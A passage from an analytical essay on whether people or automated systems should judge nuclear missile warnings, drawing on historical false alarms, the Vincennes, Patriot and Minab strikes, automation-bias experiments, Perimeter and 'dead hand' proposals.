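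However, much of what the officers did could have been written down as a rule. One such rule would prevent anyone from acting until a second kind of sensor had reported the same attack. It would have stopped the alarm of 1983, and those of 1979 and 1980 if the computer applying it had read the sensors directly. It would have been little use in 1960, because there was no second kind of sensor and the rule would have blocked true warnings as well. In 1995 the rocket was real, so a second sensor might have confirmed the launch. A rule that compared radar tracks with announced launches would have done better. Borning concluded that the United States had been nowhere near launching in 1979 and 1980, and he credited both human judgement and NORAD's requirement for independent confirmation.

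People wrote some of the best rules only after an alarm had shown the need for them, as SAC did when it told its duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with the direct feeds. A person writing rules for Thule in 1959 would probably not have mentioned the moon. This is a strong argument for having people study every failure and revise the system. It is a weaker argument for having them improvise during an alarm, because a general rule requiring confirmation guards against many causes that nobody has thought of. Such a rule does not guard against a fault that both sensors share, and it may delay or block a true warning. A person may do better than the rule in those cases, but none of the known alarms tested this.

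Human hunches can also err towards launch. In Gates's account of the telephone call, Brzezinski believed the warning and wanted to hit back. Borning noted that Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983 more than two hours after it had entered their airspace, so even a fairly long interval did not prevent the mistake. He expected that in a crisis officers would judge worse and be less willing to blame the computer. He also cited worrying figures on alcohol and drug abuse among military personnel with access to nuclear weapons.

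It is very difficult to measure how good these officers' judgement is. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. To tell which, a researcher would collect many forecasts of 70% and check whether about 70% of them came true. This is hard to do in national security because the important events are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and the most important judgements are often secret. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even, and his single correct report could reflect good judgement or luck.

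The claim that a person does better than *any* rule is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend the claim that a person can add something to a rule. Suppose a launch requires both that the rule be satisfied and that a person agree. Even a poor judge, who wrongly agreed with 45% of the false warnings that satisfied the rule, would prevent 55% of the false launches. This requires his mistakes to be independent of the rule's, so he needs more information than the rule's output. He could also block the response to a real attack. If the rule detected 95% of real attacks and he wrongly dismissed 10% of those, the system would respond to only 85.5% of real attacks.

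### Whether software could supply the context

Licklider did not think people would always have to fill the gaps. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that the period of partnership "may be 10 or 500" years.

Language models can now read news reports, diplomatic statements and launch notices faster than a duty officer can. In 1995, software could have compared Norway's notice with the radar track without understanding any politics. Since software can also take in context, the remaining question is whether people or machines weigh it better.

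One reason for doubt is that software has no nuclear wars to learn from, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out. Wiener made the same point in 1960, writing that gathering enough real experience would probably wipe out humanity first. Programmers would have to train the machine on war games instead. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. But Wiener also noted that commanders learn from war games, and no living officer has experience of a nuclear war either.

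Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, says in a Breaking Defense report (2025) that self-driving cars still suddenly drive into parked cars and pedestrians, even though they have abundant real-world data to learn from. He thinks nuclear command needs zero tolerance for failure. This is a good argument against letting software decide alone, but it is less convincing as an argument that people would decide better, because people also crash cars and cannot guarantee zero failures.

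Lin argues that people can sometimes sense possibilities beyond what anyone yet knows, while AI depends on data and explicit frameworks. People do this sometimes, but there appears to be no public test of whether warning officers do it more reliably than current models. According to RTVI, Orlando points to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and to ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning. Both examples are old (GPT-4 dates from 2023), and neither is strong evidence about the systems a military might adopt today.

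### Facts and values

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay are well known for arguing that AI makes people more important in war. But the main job they give people, in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), is different from the one in the four premises. The 2020 essay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction is "the process of filling in missing information", and machine learning makes it cheaper. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Cheaper prediction increases the demand for judgement and for good data, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

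The rule for deferring a launch combines a predicted probability, *p*, with judgements of the losses from a false launch (*F*), a missed attack (*M*) and a delay (*d*). On this view, the machine fills in missing facts as far as its data allow, and people supply the values.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the division of work between humans and machines to depend on how much data is available and how hard the judgement is. The last column of the table extends their scheme to nuclear command.

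| Data | Judgement | What Goldfarb and Lindsay expect | A comparable nuclear task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Defined | Automation works well, as in logistics | Recognising the heat of a familiar rocket |
| Sparse | Defined | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors | Launching automatically when two sensors agree |
| Plentiful | Difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | Sorting through reports during a crisis |
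| Sparse | Difficult | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command | Deciding whether and how to retaliate |

The advantage in the last row is comparative, since people also make mistakes with sparse data. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge a vast literature on the obstacles to clear human judgement. They also expect adversaries to target that judgement with disinformation, much as they might corrupt the data a machine learns from.

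A leader could in principle settle the values in advance and have programmers write them into the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this can work when someone can precisely define the conditions for each action. That is hard to do for retaliation, because the right response may depend on who attacked, what they destroyed, and whether anything could still be saved. A leader may not know in peacetime how he would weigh those factors.

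### Reasons that would survive a perfect sensor

If sensors never made mistakes and everybody knew at once where each missile had come from and where it would land, the argument that a person must supply missing facts would largely disappear. Moral responsibility, legal authority and reluctance to kill would still be reasons to keep the decision in human hands.

The rule for deferring a launch cannot represent these reasons as it stands, because it assigns no loss to a launch in response to a real attack. But such a launch might kill millions of people. If *R* is the loss that a leader attaches to those deaths, launching is better than holding back only when

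*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M* − *R*).

With *F* at 1,000 and *M* at 100, as before, an *R* of 50 raises the threshold from about 91% to about 95%. If *R* is 100 or more, no degree of certainty is enough. A leader may be sure that an attack is under way and still think it wrong to retaliate, for instance because retaliation would no longer protect anyone.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, holds that only human leaders should make such decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) presents this view as part of a growing international consensus. One possible reason for it is that only a person can be held responsible for the deaths, even if a computer would make fewer mistakes.

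In a lawsuit still pending when Borning wrote, a plaintiff named Johnson argued that the US defense secretary was operating a launch-on-warning capability. Johnson claimed that this usurped Congress's power to declare war and unlawfully handed presidential powers to subordinates, since the president would have no time to decide. Both complaints were about who has the legal authority to decide, so they would apply even if every warning were true.

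Reluctance to kill has more to do with character. Lin thinks wisdom, compassion and mercy belong in nuclear decisions, and that people who feel no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make them. He leaves open whether computers might one day have such qualities. RTVI's account of Orlando includes a similar point, that doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable. Doubt belongs partly to the argument about information, because better data could remove it but would not remove horror at killing. One objection from those who favour an automatic response is that reluctance may make an adversary doubt that retaliation would follow.

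These arguments call for people at different points in the chain of command. Somebody near the sensors needs separate data to catch a false warning, and the freedom to report that the machine is wrong. The arguments about responsibility and legal authority concern the person who gives the order. Petrov could question the warning but had no authority to launch. A president who sees only a computer's summary may be unable to question it, despite having that authority.

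## When the person in the loop is not an independent check

To catch a machine's mistakes, the person in the loop needs information that the machine has not already interpreted, enough time to examine it, and the authority to stop the action.

The poor judge in the earlier example wrongly agreed with 45% of false warnings, and was useful only because his mistakes were independent of the machine's. Suppose instead that for a share *b* of the false warnings he has only the machine's output to go on, and so agrees with it. For the rest, he wrongly agrees at his usual rate, *e*. The share of false warnings he approves is then

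*b* + (1 − *b*) × *e*.

If *b* is 80% and *e* is 45%, he approves 89% of them. With perfect judgement (*e* = 0) he would still approve 80%, so replacing him with someone wiser helps much less than giving him something else to look at.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's statements with data recorded by the ship's computers. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

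The F-14 report came from an operator who had read a military code on his console, but the recordings contained no such code from the airliner. Investigators thought he had probably picked it up from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

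*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the incident as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. It says that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Fogarty's findings support a narrower claim. Aegis had the correct altitude and code, which did not amount to an identification, and the crew misread or misreported them rather than reading them correctly and refusing to believe them.

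Rogers had the authority to hold his fire, and he had information from people as well as from a computer, but what the people told him was wrong. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a small display and call it out. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

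A person therefore needs to be independent of the machine's conclusions, but the machine's measurements may still be the best evidence available. The NORAD crews of 1979 and 1980 also relied on machines when they checked false displays against data straight from the sensors. Rogers had no comparable view of the raw data, and with only a few minutes, he had little chance to ask for one.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

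Fifteen years later, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system made nearly the opposite mistake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The Army's practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings by default made the problem worse.

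The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shows how little information the Patriot crew had. Their computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so they believed it was heading for them. The battery received no friendly identification signal from the Tornado, whose transponder had probably failed. It also lacked the communication links its headquarters could have used to give it a wider picture of the air traffic.

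The crew had about a minute to decide. Instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had the formal authority to wait, but nothing in their training encouraged them to do so.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. The 2003 war was very different. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, and even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. Neither the computer nor the crews who trusted its classification allowed for how much more common friendly aircraft were than enemy missiles.

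### The school at Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, which makes a stray missile unlikely. The people who planned this conventional attack had far more time than a missile-warning crew, but several stages of human review failed to stop it.

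By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources saying officials intended to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest. The fullest public account of its findings is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on anonymous officials who took part in the inquiry. The Pentagon's report may differ from their account.

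The error in the data is the best-established part. US databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although the walls and entrances separating the school from the base were complete by 2017. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command, which carried out the strike, created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

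The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Commercial images from 2018 already showed a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. Either the officials' images were older, or nobody recognised what was in them.

The role of AI is less clear. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, merges more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Officials in the inquiry said some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for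 spotting gaps in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nothing made public so far shows that an AI misidentified the school, and the wrong label was already in the data Maven received.

People still had to approve the target, but they did so in a hurry. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven shortened much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who assess the risk to civilians. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed Minab. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

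In a report carried by the California television station KEYT, CNN's sources described a different failure, in which senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date and approved the strikes for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. This is hard to reconcile with the other account, in which staff took the absence of a warning from a machine to mean that the data were sound. Both accounts may be true of different people or different systems, but they call for different remedies.

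According to the Los Angeles Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the legal conclusion in September that the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and it considered this worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

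Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives its sources' verdict in the title. It also points out that reviewers with old information, and no recent images to compare it with, had little reason to doubt the target. That makes the number of reviewers a poor measure of safety. If *n* people must all approve, and each judges independently whenever there is something to go on, the share of errors that gets through is

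*b* + (1 − *b*) × *e*^*n*.

With *b* at 80% and *e* at 45%, one reviewer lets through 89% of the errors and five reviewers let through 80.4%. Adding four reviewers helps little because all five read the same database entry. If none of the errors were hidden in shared data, five reviewers would let through only about 2%.

### Experiments on automation bias

Investigations show how people failed in particular cases, but not how often such failures happen. Researchers have tried to measure this in experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Much of the early research came from aviation. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, reviewed that research in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She advised against high levels of automation in military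 command, where conditions change quickly and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. She also warned that keeping people involved would not by itself prevent automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger study, published in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

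In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the statistical model, when the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. People switched more often in the harder rounds, and slightly more often when told that the adviser had extensive testing.

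However, people have good reason to switch when they cannot do a task and their adviser probably can. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin. The advice was right only about half the time, but participants had no way of knowing that. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people defer to a machine than of when they defer too much.

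Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), and the comparison group did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

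Those totals also include rounds in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds, so cadets followed wrong advice roughly 8% of the time and the public 18%. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which uses only the rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same rates, 8.3% and 18.2%. An 8% chance of repeating a machine's obvious mistake is good for an identification exercise but would be alarming in someone guarding against an accidental nuclear launch.

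Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are doubtful. The researchers say they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had been right the first time and kept their answer.

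Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their training, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI and were more accurate during practice (77% against 52%), but neither measure predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference could also come from how West Point selects its students, other parts of military training, or the three years between the surveys.

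The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and it is usually sensible to trust tested equipment more. But the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, and a nuclear warning system would always be described as extensively tested. An officer who trusts well-tested equipment would be highly confident in it even when it failed in a way the tests did not cover.

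The experiment could detect only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not detect cases where people failed to act because a machine raised no alert, which is what officials say happened with Maven. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published on missile-warning officers or the leaders they would advise.

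### When people handle only the rare failures

A 12-minute experiment cannot show how years of waiting affect a person. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, examined this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. People also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may be a beginner again when they have to take over. The job may also need more skill than before, because something unusual has gone wrong.

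People are also bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep full attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

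American warning staff in 1980 were not quite in this position, because their frequent conferences gave them constant practice in recognising harmless events. If software now filters out more of those events before people see them, the staff will get less practice.

Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to the president, who would join only at the last conference. She noted that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they took control, so they could get a feel for what the process was doing. In Marsh's model, a president would have 14 to 21 minutes to understand an ICBM attack and decide how to respond.

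More reliable machines make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Bainbridge concluded from the same paradox that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training their operators.

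### Restoring the check

Bainbridge did not think the problem was hopeless, and many people who work on these systems regard it as one of training and design. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued that its crews practised set routines instead of developing the expertise they needed. The West Point results are consistent with the idea that training helps. But they come from students identifying aircraft in a survey for a small amount of course credit, and a crisis would be much more stressful.

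The evidence for independent displays is stronger, because officers used them to reject the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. The machine's own explanations are a poor substitute, because they can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow.

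Software may be able to provide some of this second look. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. For nuclear warning, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could check sensor readings for signs of faulty equipment. These ideas are useful, but a program that reads the same outdated database may repeat its errors. Staff may also come to treat the absence of a flag as approval, as some reportedly did with Maven.

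The Tornado inquiry gives the clearest evidence for a right to delay, since the computer would probably have corrected itself if the Patriot crew had waited. But the inquiry could say this only in hindsight, and if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the crew. In missile warning, a right to delay is useful against an ICBM, which leaves time for radar to confirm the warning, but much less useful against a missile from a nearby submarine.

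Minab also shows that a check can disappear even when everyone still has the authority to stop. The civilian-harm review was optional for planners, and if CNN's sources are right, a commander in a hurry could also set aside the warnings about old data. A safeguard against haste needs to be hard for people in a hurry to bypass, for instance through a rule that only someone outside the operation can waive it.

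Commanders could find out how well an arrangement works by inserting false warnings into exercises without telling the staff which ones are false. An officer would have to reject 59 false warnings in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that he wrongly accepts fewer than 5%. That is far more than the few serious alarms on record, but feasible over a few years of training. The exercises would also have to include simulated real attacks, because an officer who rejected every warning would pass a test made up only of false ones. They would have to run on separate equipment, since the alarm of November 1979 began when a simulated attack appeared on a live display.

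### Conditions for an independent check

Anyone judging a particular human role, in nuclear command or elsewhere, can ask whether it meets these conditions:

- The person can see at least one relevant measurement or record that has not passed through the software whose output he is checking.
- He can tell how old the information is and which sources are out of action, so that he does not mistake a machine's silence for good news.
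- In the fastest attack that planners consider realistic, the time left to him is longer than the time the comparison takes in exercises.
- He is allowed to answer that he cannot tell, and the action then waits for more evidence or for somebody else's decision.
- People who want the action to go ahead cannot skip his review or overrule it for the sake of speed.
- His superiors do not punish a mistaken refusal so much more heavily than a mistaken approval that agreeing with the machine is always the safer choice for him.
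- He regularly practises on unfamiliar cases, both false and real, and somebody keeps a record of both kinds of mistake.
- If several people must approve, at least two of them use different sources of information.

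## The case for automatic response when time is short

If warheads would arrive before a person could choose a response, requiring a person to decide amounts to choosing to absorb the attack. An enemy who expects that delay may strike because of it. Advocates of prompt or automatic response therefore claim that it makes nuclear war less likely, since nobody would start a war in which retaliation was certain.

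This claim could hold despite the false alarms, because an automatic response might prevent more wars than it starts. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and that a war begun by mistake is as bad as one begun on purpose. It then prevents 0.009 wars a year, and is the safer choice if it launches by mistake less than once in about 111 years. Marsh estimates one single-sensor false alarm a year, which is far too many, and one double false alarm in 19,000 years, which would be acceptable if the sensors really were independent. But nobody can measure how much an automatic response would reduce the chance of an attack.

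The size of that reduction depends on what the enemy expects. Let *G* be his gain from a first strike that goes unanswered, *C* his loss if retaliation comes, and *q* the chance that it comes. On average, attacking leaves him better off only if *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *C*). If he would lose ten times as much from retaliation as he could gain, a chance of about 9% is enough to deter him, and even a slow human leader probably provides that. In a severe crisis, though, he may expect an attack himself. If he thinks he will lose *L* by holding back, the limit rises to (*G* + *L*)/(*G* + *C*). With *G* at 1, *C* at 10 and *L* at 5, only a chance of retaliation above 55% deters him. Automatic response therefore adds most to deterrence when both sides already expect war, which is also when officers are most likely to believe a false warning.

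### The dispute over launch on warning

Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American officials disagreed about launching on warning long before they had the equipment for it. In 1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give the United States time to fire its missiles before Soviet warheads destroyed them. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, firmly opposed launching on warning. A witness remembered him telling an Air Force general that the country would never do it, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure enough survived.

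In 1968 planners at the Strategic Air Command studied the threat of a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above American silos to keep the missiles from launching. They thought firing on warning was the best military response but politically unacceptable. In 1970 Harold Brown, not yet defense secretary, argued that merely being able to fire on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet first strike "relatively risky and unattractive". Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but conceded that the country might be forced into it if its missiles were vulnerable.

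Some officials wanted the deterrent effect of a quick launch without committing to one. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research organisation, recommended developing the ability to launch quickly without declaring a policy of doing so. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials also preferred to leave Moscow uncertain. Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation at arms talks in 1970, had earlier accepted that Soviet uncertainty might help to deter an attack, but thought it riskier for Moscow to misunderstand American policy.

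Under President Carter, Defense Department analysts studied launch under attack as a way to protect land-based missiles. They agreed in 1978 that it might strengthen deterrence but rejected it as an alternative to modernising the missiles. If the president lost contact, someone well briefed would have to take over his authority very quickly. The analysts accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

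In the autumn of 1979, William Odom, the White House aide, also doubted that the sensors could establish that the missile fields were under attack. He objected too that the plan aimed many of the retaliating missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty, and that those missiles' explosions might destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. The NORAD alarm that November bears only on his doubt about the sensors. They correctly showed that no missiles were coming, which is a different task from identifying the targets of a real attack.

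Brown, by then defense secretary, supported the option, and the US war plan included it from 1 October 1979. Two years later, analysts in the Reagan administration reported that the option was very unlikely to work. In one of their scenarios, attacks on the command system came only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface, and no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough.

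In National Security Decision Directive 13, President Reagan told the government not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", though an advocate of automation could take the short time available as proof that people had to leave the chain. The government was to keep Soviet planners very unsure how the United States would respond, and to be ready to launch its bombers, which it could recall. The aim was to get some of the deterrence of launch on warning without promising to fire. The danger of a mistake remained, because the uncertainty would be believable only if the missiles were ready to launch quickly.

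Soviet practice is less clear. US intelligence told Carter that up to 70% of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes, but this does not establish that Soviet forces had orders to launch on warning. Bruce Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy, while Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has denied that the Soviet Union had such a posture.

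### Models of accidental war

In the early 1980s, several academics tried to calculate how likely a fast response was to start a war by mistake. Bernard Bereanu's model, as Marsh summarises it, links the warning and launch systems of both superpowers. A false alarm in the American warning system triggers an American launch. The Soviet warning system detects that launch and triggers a Soviet one. Bereanu assumed that computers would take over more and more human decisions, so nobody in his model stops the false alarm from leading to a launch.

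The second half of the chain is the more plausible, because once one country has fired, the other's warning is true. The doubtful step is the first launch, and either country can make it. If *f* is a country's number of false alarms a year and *h* the chance that one leads to a launch, the expected number of accidental wars a year is roughly

*f*₁ × *h*₁ + *f*₂ × *h*₂.

Bereanu's assumption sets *h* at 1. The sum also means that a cautious country remains exposed to the other's mistakes.

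Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, of Illinois State University, modeled how alarms could lead to war, using a computer simulation and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting times. In their model, staff try to resolve each alarm before the country must use its missiles or lose them. If they take too long, retaliation is automatic. The number of wars is the number of alarms multiplied by the share that are not resolved in time.

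A simple version with invented resolution times shows how sensitive such a model is. If the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of *m* minutes, the share of alarms that take longer than *T* minutes to resolve is e^(−*T*/*m*). Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as an alarm, which gives 149 alarms for 1980.

| Average time to resolve an alarm | Wars if 3 minutes are available | Wars if 14 minutes are available |
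|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 7 a year | one in about 8,000 years |
| 2 minutes | about 33 a year | one in about 7 years |

Marsh replied that the earlier authors had hardly considered NORAD and had left out the actual decision process. She said that one computer system reported warnings and a separate one controlled launches, with trained staff judging the data at every step. The alarm of 3 June 1980 supports her. NORAD took about 15 minutes to judge it false, longer than a typical submarine missile's flight, and nobody fired. She even thought a slow conference could be helpful, because if a display predicts impact in 10 minutes and nothing has exploded after 15, there has probably been no launch.

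Her reply describes the American system of 1985, in which people interrupted Bereanu's chain. A country that removed those people to save time would make its system more like his model.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives the usual account of how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked the communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

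Public knowledge of Perimeter comes largely from a few people. Blair described it in the American press in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later gave a fuller account, and the journalist David Hoffman used him as a source for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In Yarynich's and Hoffman's accounts, a small crew in the bunker had to take the final step of firing command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

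*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a War on the Rocks article by two advocates of an American equivalent, describes a different trigger. In its account, the command rockets launch when the leaders lose contact with their forces, and it does not mention explosion sensors or a crew. A system with that trigger could respond to a communications failure as if it were a war. It is also uncertain whether Perimeter still works. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that it works and has been improved, but outsiders cannot check.

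If the usual account is right, Perimeter is much less exposed to false warnings than a system that launches on satellite and radar data, because moonrise, sunlit clouds and a broken chip do not shake the ground or release radiation. Perimeter may also have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait, because they could ride out a first strike without losing the chance to retaliate.

The system's weak point is its use of silence as evidence, because silence adds little to the evidence of an explosion if the explosion caused it. A single accidental or terrorist detonation in Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the link, and neither signal would identify who was responsible. The crew could refuse to fire, but in a sealed bunker they might have no other information to check the system's readings against.

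### An American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the president's time to decide. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. They considered three remedies: forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and new American missiles placed close enough to put adversaries under the same pressure. They saw drawbacks in all three, so they added a fourth, an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

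Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described Lowther and McGiffin's solution as giving AI control over the launch button. This fairly summarizes the fourth option, but Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their main concern, whichever remedy the country chose, was that decision time was shrinking. They also acknowledged that AI has failed many times.

Their War on the Rocks follow-up, about five years later, proposed a system with two modes. In manual mode, software processes the warning data and shows the president the response closest to the one he chose in peacetime. In automatic mode, the software authorises that response itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy he had done so. At each stage, several algorithms of different design would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not.

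This arrangement settles in advance how the president wants to respond, but the software still has to determine whether an attack is happening. Several algorithms may all be wrong if they use the same corrupted data, even if their designs differ. Calling in a person when their results differ is sensible, but it brings back the delay in ambiguous cases. The software would also have to match an unforeseen attack to the nearest scenario on its list. Because it would act on warning, it would be vulnerable to false alarms that could not trigger Perimeter as usually described.

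Lowther and McGiffin make a better point about preparation. They say that presidents do not take part in the exercises that rehearse nuclear decisions, and propose that each president work through possible attacks with advisers soon after the election. A president could do that without switching on an automatic mode.

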